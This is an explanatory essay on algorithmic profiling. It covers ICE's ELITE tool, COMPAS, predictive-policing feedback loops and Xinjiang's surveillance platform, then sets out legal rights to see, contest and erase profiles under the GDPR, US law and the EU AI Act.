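Welfare offices can find some errors without prediction. DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million because it didn't count income from other benefits, which the auditor says it could often have found in its own records. Offices could also look for people who receive too little. DWP estimates that claimants missed out on £3.7 billion in 2025–26 because of their own mistakes, such as not reporting a change that would have raised their payments. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people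 who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Such an algorithm would make mistakes too, but the people it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

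## Profiling by police, border and immigration agencies

Unlike welfare offices, which score people who have asked them for money, police and immigration agencies often look for people who have never contacted them and may be avoiding them. They therefore depend heavily on data from other organisations. A wrong flag can also do more damage than one in a welfare system, because it may send armed officers to someone's door.

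### How an agency builds a file

Suppose Maria came to the United States as a student and later became a citizen. An immigration agency could put together a file on her like this:

1. *Its own records.* Her old visa application has her photograph and the address where she lived at the time.
2. *Other departments' files.* Tax, health and vehicle records may have a newer address.
3. *Licence-plate readings.* Cameras beside roads and on patrol cars record passing plates with the time and place, which can show where she usually parks at night.
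4. *Bought data.* Brokers sell addresses and phone locations.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the US, has long used data that state and local bodies generate, including police and jail records, according to American Dragnet's *ICE built its surveillance dragnet by amassing data*.

Agencies can also buy data to avoid having to ask a judge for a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location history from a phone company. Agencies have argued that this ruling doesn't apply to location data that anyone can buy. In 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, found that ICE and two other agencies had used such data without following privacy rules.

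That finding documents actual use. A contract is weaker evidence because it shows only what an agency could do. In 2025, for example, ICE bought software from the company Penlink that can search phone locations, but the purchase doesn't show whose phones ICE looked up.

### ELITE, a map of possible targets

There is unusually good public evidence about ELITE, a tool that the data-analysis company Palantir supplies to ICE. DHS's official list of AI systems, under *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, describes a modest program in which commercial language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, and officers review the results before acting on them. ICE has used ELITE since June 2025. DHS decided that it was not a "high-impact" system because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data". That decision probably exempts ICE from federal risk-management rules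 for AI, as *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) points out.

According to the user guide, as reported in 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, officers see a map of potential targets, a file on each person and a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Some of the addresses come from the health department. DHS doesn't mention the map or the score in its entry.

Both descriptions could be accurate. DHS may count only the extraction of addresses as AI and treat the map as ordinary software. But then its decision about impact covers only a small part of what officers use. Some other claims about ELITE go further than the evidence:

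| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Language models extract addresses from criminal records | DHS's official entry |
| Officers see a map, personal files and address scores | The user guide |
| Officers used the map to choose where to go | Sworn testimony in Oregon |
| ICE passed wrongly shared health insurance records to Palantir | Court filings |
| Those records appeared in ELITE | Inference, since the filings establish only the transfer |
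| ELITE is part of ImmigrationOS, a $30 million Palantir contract | Inference from similar descriptions of the two |
| ELITE scores how dangerous or deportable people are | Not documented, although the guide refers to "prioritizing high-value targets", as the ACLU notes |

Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026) reports the value of the ImmigrationOS contract, which runs through 2027. Engelberg-Nolan and her co-authors consider the overlap with ELITE substantial but the contractual link unresolved.

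An address score can be useful for choosing a neighbourhood and still be a poor basis for an arrest. Suppose the map shows 40 people in an apartment complex, each with a 70% chance of still living there. Officers can expect 28 of them to live there, so the complex is a promising place to look. But there is a 30% chance that any one of them has moved. If ELITE still lists Maria's old address, officers may find the next tenant. The score also covers only where people live, so even a perfect score wouldn't establish whether officers may lawfully arrest them.

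### From a map to an arrest

Testimony in an Oregon lawsuit has shown how officers used the map in operations in late 2025. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that one officer compared ELITE to Google Maps and said it showed people with an "immigration nexus". That phrase could mean any past contact with the immigration authorities, so it could include a citizen like Maria. ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

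In Woodburn, ICE sent a team to an apartment complex that one officer called "target rich", because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal or immigration nexus. Officers read out number plates at random for a colleague to check. When a man got into a white van, they found its registered owner was on a target list and followed the van without confirming who was driving.

During the arrests, an officer photographed a woman known in court as M-J-M-A- and searched for her face with an app called Mobile Fortify. It returned a "similar person", but the officer wasn't sure it was her. A second search returned someone else.

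Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found in February 2026 that ICE had probably broken the law. He barred its officers from making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless they first establish probable cause that the person is likely to escape before they can get a warrant, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The government replied that it had already told officers in a January memo to make and record this judgment, but Kasubhai doubted that they were following it. In June he let the case proceed for everyone arrested in this way. ICE has appealed both decisions, according to Public Citizen's *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons*.

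The order restricts arrests but still lets ICE use ELITE in Oregon. The testimony is strong evidence of how one team worked, but it can't show how accurate the leads are nationally. The team also had a verbal target of eight arrests a day, which would have pressured officers to act on weak leads whatever software they used.

### Tax and health records

In 2025 ICE asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS sent 47,289, or 3.7%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), for about 90% of the people whose addresses it sent, the IRS checked that the name and tax number from ICE matched its own records, without comparing addresses. ICE only had to enter a five- or nine-digit number where the zip code would go, and some address entries read "Unknown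 Address".

A full name and a tax number together are strong evidence of identity, so most of the matches were probably right, but the agencies didn't meet two legal conditions for sharing the data. An agency requesting this information must already have an address for the taxpayer, and the IRS may give the information only to staff "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal case. One ICE employee received all the responses. These conditions make it hard to request data on a million people at once, which may be why the agencies didn't comply.

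Courts have distinguished between the agencies' written agreement and what the agencies did. In February 2026 an appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to block the agreement, because the law lets the IRS disclose addresses after a proper request. In September it upheld a ban on the matching procedure. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the judges also warned that officials could face civil and criminal penalties for wilful unlawful disclosure. A Massachusetts judge had already barred ICE from using the addresses it received, and the government has appealed.

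The dispute over Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows how hard it is to enforce a limit on shared data. In August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily stopped health officials from sharing records from the states that had sued. He found no sign that the agencies had weighed the possible disruption to Medicaid (*CA v. HHS Order*, 2025). In December he allowed officials to share basic details, such as home addresses, of people without lawful status.

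In January 2026 health officials sent ICE data on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally, and ICE passed it to Palantir, according to Joffe-Block (2026) in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. Chhabria paused the sharing in May. ICE was supposed to delete the file, but health officials later sent it again by mistake, and ICE found that half a dozen users still had the January version. An ICE official said staff had deleted the second file and had not used it for law enforcement, but could not promise that there were no other copies. In September Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas (Becker's, *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*).

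### Lists of people who might be violent

ELITE's documented score estimates where someone lives. Some police forces have gone further and tried to predict who will commit or suffer violence. Chicago's police began the best-known attempt, the Strategic Subject List, in the early 2010s. An early version ranked people partly by whether they had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim.

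*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated a 2013 version with 426 names by comparing the people on the list with similar people who were not. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list also didn't lower the city's homicide rate. Officers had received little guidance on how to help the people on it, and the researchers suspected that some officers used it to find suspects after a shooting.

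Of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the year after the list appeared, three were on it. That means 0.7% of the people on the list were killed, compared with about 0.015% of the city's population, so they faced more than 40 times the average risk. But the list was still little use for predicting individual deaths, because more than 99% of the people on it were not killed that year and it included fewer than 1% of the victims.

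A later version scored nearly 400,000 people. The police stopped using it in November 2019, and the city's inspector general criticised its unreliable scores and its use of arrests that had not led to convictions.

London's Metropolitan Police introduced a narrower programme called V100 in 2023. It ranks men reported for violence against women and girls, giving more weight to serious and repeated offences, and concentrates investigators on the 100 at the top. This seems easier to defend than Chicago's approach, because the list starts from specific allegations instead of social connections, and police respond by investigating those allegations. But reports are not convictions, and the convictions the force has publicised don't show how many it would have obtained without the list.

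### COMPAS and two correct percentages

COMPAS, sold by a company then called Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Some US judges see the score when deciding bail or sentences. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years.

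Their published counts work out like this, treating medium and high scores as "higher risk":

| Out of every 1,000 defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, arrested again | 370 | 206 |
| Higher risk, not arrested again | 218 | 142 |
| Lower risk, arrested again | 144 | 188 |
| Lower risk, not arrested again | 268 | 464 |

ProPublica looked at defendants who were not arrested again. COMPAS had rated 218 of the 486 Black defendants in this group (45%) as higher risk, compared with 142 of the 606 white defendants (23%). Black defendants who were not rearrested were therefore almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated higher risk.

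Northpointe replied by comparing the Black and white defendants who were rated higher risk. Of the 588 Black defendants with that rating, 370 (63%) were arrested again, as were 206 of the 348 white defendants (59%). The rating therefore predicted rearrest about equally well for both groups. The company argued that this was the right comparison because a judge knows a defendant's score but not what the defendant will do later.

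All four percentages are correct. The base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so Chouldechova's equation rules out equal error rates if a high-risk score is to imply the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Northpointe's measure helps a judge decide how much to trust a score, while ProPublica's shows who is harmed when scores are wrong.

The dispute distracted somewhat from the modest accuracy of the predictions. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and that a model with only two features, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well.

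Both sides also counted arrests, which depend partly on where police look, so neither comparison can show how much of the difference in base rates results from policing.

### When patrols create the record

The same problem can reinforce itself when police use past records to decide where to patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explains this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded crime, red for the North district and blue for the South. Every morning the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the district of that colour, learning nothing about the other district that day. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

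Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime, every patrol finds one crime, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first draw is equally likely to send the police to either district. If they go North, the urn then contains two red balls and one blue, so the chance of going North again is 2/3. After two days, the urn is equally likely to contain three red balls and one blue, two of each, or one red and three blue.

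This pattern continues, so after any number of days every possible split of patrols between the two districts is equally likely. In the long run there is a 20% chance that one district gets more than 90% of the patrols, and only a 10% chance that each gets between 45% and 55%. Both districts have the same amount of crime throughout, so any uneven split is the result of early luck.

More data doesn't help, because one new ball changes the split a lot on the second day but hardly at all once the urn contains 10,000. The split settles near wherever the early draws pushed it, and an analyst would see a stable pattern supported by thousands of records.

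Biased records have a similar effect. If the police had patrolled the North twice as often in the past, the urn might start with 20 red balls and 10 blue. The North's expected share of patrols would stay at 67%, and in about two out of three runs its final share would be between 58% and 75%. If one district had slightly more crime, almost every patrol in the model would eventually go there, far more than the difference would justify.

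Ensign and colleagues propose a correction in which the police, after finding a crime, draw a second ball and add the new record only if that ball is the other colour. With 20 red balls and 10 blue, the chance of adding a red ball is 2/3 × 1/3 and the chance of adding a blue one is 1/3 × 2/3, so both are 2/9. The districts now gain records equally often, and the split moves towards 50:50.

But the correction assumes that a patrol is equally likely to record the same behaviour in both districts. If officers in the North make arrests for things that officers in the South ignore, and so record twice as many crimes per patrol, even the corrected urn will settle at 67% for the North. The model also leaves out crimes that patrols prevent. Victims call the police regardless of where patrols are, and Ensign and colleagues found that including these calls weakens the feedback without removing it.

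A randomised trial in Los Angeles produced more reassuring evidence. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days when an algorithm chose the areas officers patrolled with arrests on days when human analysts chose them. The ethnic mix of arrests was much the same. Officers made more arrests in the places the algorithm picked, but not after the researchers adjusted for the higher crime rates there.

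Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol, a company that sold such software, but the random assignment makes the comparison credible. Still, it wouldn't reveal any biases the analysts and the algorithm shared. The algorithm predicted burglary and car crime, which victims usually report themselves, so the urn model fits it less well than it fits drug offences, which police mostly discover by looking for them. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) simulated an algorithm trained on drug records from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimates of drug use were similar for both groups. No police force followed those predictions, so the simulation shows a risk rather than actual harm.

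### The case for profiling

There is some evidence that software can help police choose where to patrol. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) found that an algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as analysts did, and that patrols that followed it reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. A trial of a different system in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction, so the benefit seems to depend on the system and on what officers do with it.

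Scores might also keep people out of jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used New York City bail records to simulate release decisions by an algorithm. The algorithm could have reduced jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime, or crime by up to 25% without jailing more people. Judges would not follow a score perfectly, so these figures are closer to upper limits than forecasts, but they are a good reason not to assume that officials do better without a model.

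DHS makes a similar argument for ELITE, claiming that automatic extraction saves officers time and gives them better leads. Accurate addresses would also mean fewer visits to the wrong home. But there are no public accuracy figures for the tool to support this, and the testimony in Oregon suggests the opposite.

The case for profiling is weaker when the target is rare. A programme such as e-Borders looks for people far less common than burglars. Suppose 10 million travellers cross a border in a year and 100 of them are planning an attack. A system flags 90 of the 100 and only 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 10,090 people, of whom about 10,000, or more than 99%, are innocent. For half the flags to be right, it could flag only about one innocent traveller in 111,000.

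Officials could reasonably accept 10,000 short interviews to find 90 attackers, but detaining 10,090 people would be much harder to justify. An agency is also unlikely to have a system this accurate, because rare events provide few past cases for training and testing.

### Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, flags led to detention. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch had a phone app taken apart to see what information it prompted officials to collect and which behaviour it treated as suspicious. Officials used the app with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the region's main police data system.

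The platform combined personal records with data from checkpoints, cameras and home visits. It flagged people for reasons such as using too much electricity or having a phone that went offline. It also sent officials to investigate mismatches, such as a driver buying petrol for a car registered to someone else. Many of the tests that Human Rights Watch found were simple conditions, like those in e-Borders, and needed no machine learning.

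Officials questioned some of the people the platform flagged and held others without trial in political education camps. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

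The rules, which the government described as counter-terrorism measures, covered so much ordinary behaviour that they would have flagged huge numbers of innocent people even if they had also found every terrorist. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, and concluded that most had been detained for lawful behaviour. The platform had flagged one woman because of calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch rang it.

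## Ways to see, contest and erase a profile

A letting agent has turned Maria down because a screening company marked her "high risk". She wants to see her file, challenge the result and have the data erased. Her rights to do so depend on where she lives. European law covers nearly all personal data, while US law has separate rules for credit reports, data brokers and, in some states, other companies.

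### Seeing the file

In the EU, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires any organisation Maria asks to tell her whether it holds data on her and to give her a copy. The organisation must normally also name the companies that received the data. But she has to know whom to ask, and she has never heard of most of the bidders in the weather app's auction.

In the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that supply reports for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and housing. A letting agent who rejects Maria because of such a report must tell her which company supplied it. She can then request her file and see who else obtained a report on her in the past year. If she disputes the missed bill, the company usually has 30 days to check it, and must delete the entry if it can't verify it. The law has special rules for ordinary credit scores but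 doesn't generally require the file to include other risk scores, so Maria may get the bill corrected without ever seeing her score of 0.67.

The 1970 law doesn't cover files that brokers sell only for marketing. Newer state laws partly fill this gap, and Tracey Reed in Oregon used one to learn which companies had bought data from Acxiom. Oregon lets a company list either the buyers of one person's data or everyone to whom it disclosed anybody's data, so a company on Reed's list may not have bought hers.

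Minnesota's law goes further. If a company profiles Maria for a decision about something as important as housing, she can ask for the reason and, where feasible, what she could have done to get a different result. If the data was wrong, she can have the decision reconsidered. But the law exempts data that the federal credit-reporting law already regulates, so these rights probably don't cover the report that lost her the flat.

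### When a score counts as a decision

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company may make a fully automated decision that seriously affects someone only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision.

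Scoring companies could deny responsibility for decisions based on their scores. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people, according to the consumer federation vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). When a woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA replied that its customers made the actual decisions.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected this argument in CJEU (2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SafeRent and Workday have used similar arguments in the US. The European answer seems better because it makes the company that can explain the score responsible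 for doing so.

The ruling depends on how the recipient uses the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If Maria's letting agent read her references carefully and treated the score as a minor factor, Article 22 would probably not apply.

### What an explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

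The court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of how the company had actually used her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. It suggested that a company could instead say how different data would have changed the result. With the invented weights used earlier, Maria's explanation could look like this:

| Change to Maria's data | Total | Predicted chance of late rent | Flagged above 0.5? |
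|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Four more months at her address | −0.8 | 0.31 | No |
| No missed bill | −1.1 | 0.25 | No |

If the bill belongs to a stranger with her name, Maria now knows that correcting the error would change the result. But in a model with hundreds of features, the company has to choose which changes to report, and it could leave out the one that would help her most.

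Dun & Bradstreet also argued that a fuller answer would reveal trade secrets. The court said that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore can't have a law that refuses access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

This stops a company from ending the matter by claiming secrecy, but it doesn't let people check the explanation themselves. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK would need the formula, the value given to each of her characteristics, and a list of other scores calculated with the same rule. The Court of Justice chose an explanation that is easier to read but harder to verify, so people have to rely on regulators and courts to catch a false one, which can take years. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that CK's rights had been infringed, and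 she was still trying to enforce that decision when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

### How German courts and SCHUFA responded

German courts disagreed about how much a claimant had to prove about a score's influence on decisions. In April 2025, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) presumed that a business that pays for scores relies on them. The court ordered a credit agency to say what the claimant's score would have been without each item of data. Three months later, the Munich appeal court required a claimant to show that a particular decision had rested mainly on the score (OLG München, 2025).

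Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed the disagreement on 21 October 2026. One claimant had received a table from SCHUFA in which the probabilities it had sent to a single bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no explanation. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes how the court divided the burden:

1. SCHUFA owes a full explanation only if another company relied heavily on the score in a decision about a contract that went against the person.
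2. The person doesn't have to prove what happened inside that company. If SCHUFA sent a score and a refusal came at around the same time, the court presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on this.
3. SCHUFA must then explain how it rated and weighted each type of data, and account for obvious puzzles such as widely different scores.

To use these rules, Maria could first ask SCHUFA for a list of the scores it has sent out about her. SCHUFA had already given the claimants such a list for the previous 12 months, according to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026). If Maria's list shows a score sent to the letting agent two days before the refusal, she can then demand the explanation. But she can't demand it if she only wants to understand her score before she applies for a flat.

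Hubrig (2026) objects in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that this turns a right to information into a way of limiting damage afterwards. That criticism seems right, because someone else will have the flat by the time Maria gets her explanation. The presumption is still a real gain, because in Germany the scoring company now has to rebut it, whereas the US Supreme Court required the people TransUnion had wrongly linked to a watch list to prove who had received their reports.

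The four cases went back to the Dresden appeal court, so the claimants don't yet have their explanations. Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been moving to a new score with 12 criteria, which it presents as more transparent. In June, vzbv was already collecting complaints that people couldn't follow the new score either, although a score with few inputs should be easier to explain.

### One request to every broker

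People used to have to write to each broker separately to delete a profile, and few did. Nearly 150 of the about 570 brokers registered in California reported no deletion requests from Californians in their latest disclosures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026).

California's Delete Act replaces those letters with one form. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), residents have been able since January 2026 to send a request to every registered broker through a state website called DROP, and more than 600 brokers were active by July. Brokers had to start responding on 1 August. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that they must check the site at least every 45 days and then delete the person's data, opt her out of sales, or record that they found no match. According to Privacy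 Rights Clearinghouse, a broker that obtains her data again must delete it again and may not sell new data about her.

*Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (MLex, 2026) reports that more than 500,000 people had signed up by late August for the state's service for requesting these deletions. That is a little over 1% of California's population, but a large number for a service less than eight months old. The figure doesn't show how many files were deleted.

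There is much less evidence about compliance, and nobody can yet say what share of the files brokers have deleted. A broker that ignores a request faces a fine of $200 a day for each person, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*, so ignoring 1,000 people for 30 days could cost it $6 million. But mandatory audits don't begin until 2028, and the state's early enforcement has focused on brokers that failed to register.

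Even full compliance would leave some of Maria's data in place. The supermarket and the phone company collected their data from her directly, so she has to ask them separately to delete it. Brokers can refuse to delete data that the law exempts, including many public records, although they must report each refusal to the state. A broker also has to match her request to its records. If it has only her old address and an email account she no longer uses, it may honestly report that it found no match.

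### What deletion leaves behind

Suppose every broker finds Maria and deletes its records. Much of what they helped to produce would remain:

| What exists | After the brokers delete their records |
|---|---|
| Copies sold to companies that aren't brokers | Remain with the buyers |
| The 0.67 in the letting agent's file | Remains until the agent deletes it |
| A model trained partly on her data | Still works as before |
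| Data on people who resemble her | Remains, so a model can still make guesses about her |

If the company in the earlier eight-tenant example deletes the row for Ben, who fell behind with his rent, the trained model does not change and still gives Maria a score of 0.67. But if the company retrains the model without that row, Maria's group contains only Ana and Chloe, her score drops to 0.5, and the company no longer flags her.

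Removing one person's record from data on millions of people would change the model almost not at all. Engineers can reduce the computation needed for retraining by dividing the data into parts and retraining only on the part that contained the deleted record, but the new model will have learned nearly the same pattern from everyone else. Amoore's point that limits on collection can miss the derivative applies even more strongly to deletion, which usually comes after the model has been trained.

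US regulators have sometimes required companies to destroy the models too. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose cameras had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, agreed in 2023 to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. It also agreed to tell other companies holding those images or algorithms to delete them, and not to use face recognition for security for five years.

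These orders are a stronger deterrent than deleting the data alone, because the company also loses the most valuable thing it made from the data. But they came after investigations into particular companies, and a person can't obtain one by filling in a form. Everalbum had already closed its app by the time of its order. The main proof of destruction is usually the company's own sworn statement. An order also can't undo earlier harm, such as staff following a Rite Aid customer around the shop.

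### What the EU forbids

The EU's AI Act forbids some uses of profiles. Since February 2025 it has banned *social scoring*, the use of AI to rate people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treat them badly. The ban applies if the treatment is unrelated to the setting the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate. It covers companies as well as governments.

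Maria's missed phone bill has some bearing on whether she will pay her rent, so a landlord who considers it probably isn't breaking the ban. Refusing her a flat because of her groceries would come much closer to breaking it. The wording leaves plenty of room for argument, and a scoring company can usually point to some statistical connection.

The Act allows other systems but classes them as high-risk, including those for credit scoring, hiring, public benefits, and life and health insurance, as well as many police and immigration tools. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of the data and allow for human oversight. People affected by certain decisions can ask what part the system played. The list doesn't include private tenant screening or car insurance, so a screening company might fall outside these rules unless its product counts as a credit score.

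The rules for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). But the European Commission had proposed delaying them as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the AI part on 7 May 2026, and Parliament voted on it on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The deal moves the start date for the uses listed above to 2 December 2027. The ban on social scoring stays in force.

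Another part of the Omnibus would change the GDPR. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the Commission's proposal would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. A lender could then claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' draft of February 2026 appears to have dropped both this change and a proposed narrower definition of personal data. By June the GDPR part had fallen well behind the AI part, and Germany's Federal Court was still applying the existing Article 22 in October. The proposal has therefore not weakened Maria's rights so far, but the final text could still differ from the member states' draft.

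### Can she challenge an inference?

The supermarket worked out for itself that Maria probably smokes, which raises the question of whether the guess counts as her personal data.

European data protection law almost certainly covers the profile a company infers about a person. The GDPR applies to any information relating to an identifiable person, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that this includes an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, it confirmed that the law also covers data a company generates itself, and that the person profiled could ask for the credit profile used against her. An earlier ruling, from 2014, held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not the applicant's personal data. A general rule in a model, such as "people who buy lighters often smoke", isn't about a particular person until someone applies it to them.

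California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see the inferences a company makes about them. But the state's general right to deletion covers only data collected from the person, so Maria might be able to see the word "smoker" but not have it erased. Grant argues in *Your Digital Doppelgänger* that US courts look for a moment when someone disclosed information, and most inferences never leave the system that made them. These inferences can still affect what a person sees or is offered.

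A right to correct errors does little against a prediction, even when the prediction counts as personal data. If Maria paid her rent on time for a year, that wouldn't prove her score of 0.67 wrong, since about one in three people with that score should pay on time. The right wouldn't help her against a correct guess that she smokes either, because there is no error to correct. She could still object to the supermarket using the guess, and European law gives extra protection to sensitive facts such as health, even when a company has only inferred them.

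In 2019, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". Before a company drew a high-risk inference, it would have to show that the data was an acceptable basis for it, that the inference was relevant to the decision, and that the data and method were reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

This would give Maria a better argument than the ones she has now. She could ask why a short stay at an address should count against someone, and demand evidence that the score predicts late rent. The German court held in its October ruling that the GDPR doesn't entitle people to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. A German rule in force since 20 November 2026 is meant to address this gap, as Pfitzer explains.

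But under this proposal, a regulator or legislature would still have to make the hardest judgement. Statistics can show whether short stays predict late rent, but not whether it is acceptable to penalise people who have just left a violent partner. A reasonable inference can also be wrong about an individual, as the one about Chloe was, so the right would remove bad methods but would not protect everyone from the mistakes that good methods still make.

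### What stricter rules cost

Companies argue that such rules take away services people want. The German technology association Bitkom (2026) criticised a draft of the new scoring rule for banning the use of address data without exception, and said the draft failed to provide legal certainty. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". These objections have some merit, because lenders that know less about applicants have to treat different people alike.

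In the tenant example, if the law made the screening company ignore missed bills, the company could group people only by how long they had lived at their address. Maria's score would fall from 0.67 to 0.5, partly at the expense of someone like Eva, who has also moved recently but has never missed a bill. Eva's score would rise from 0 to 0.5.

Chile tried something similar on a large scale in 2012, when it made credit bureaus stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of its adults. The economists Andres Liberman, Christopher Neilson, Luis Opazo and Seth Zimmerman found that borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who now looked safer to lenders and fell by 6.4% among those who now looked riskier. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Poorer people with short credit histories and no defaults were among those who lost most. This is good evidence that erasing accurate and relevant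 data can hurt people who did nothing wrong.

The GDPR also seems to have left people with fewer apps. Rebecca Janssen and her co-authors estimated that it caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to be withdrawn, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the withdrawn apps had few users, but some of the apps that were never released might have become popular.

Neither study is a strong argument against letting people see a file or demand an explanation. The Chilean law removed facts that lenders had good reason to want, while an explanation leaves those facts in place and gives Maria a chance to find the stranger's phone bill. We also can't learn much from the Chilean result about deleting a broker's guess at how much she drinks, because a lender shouldn't need that guess.
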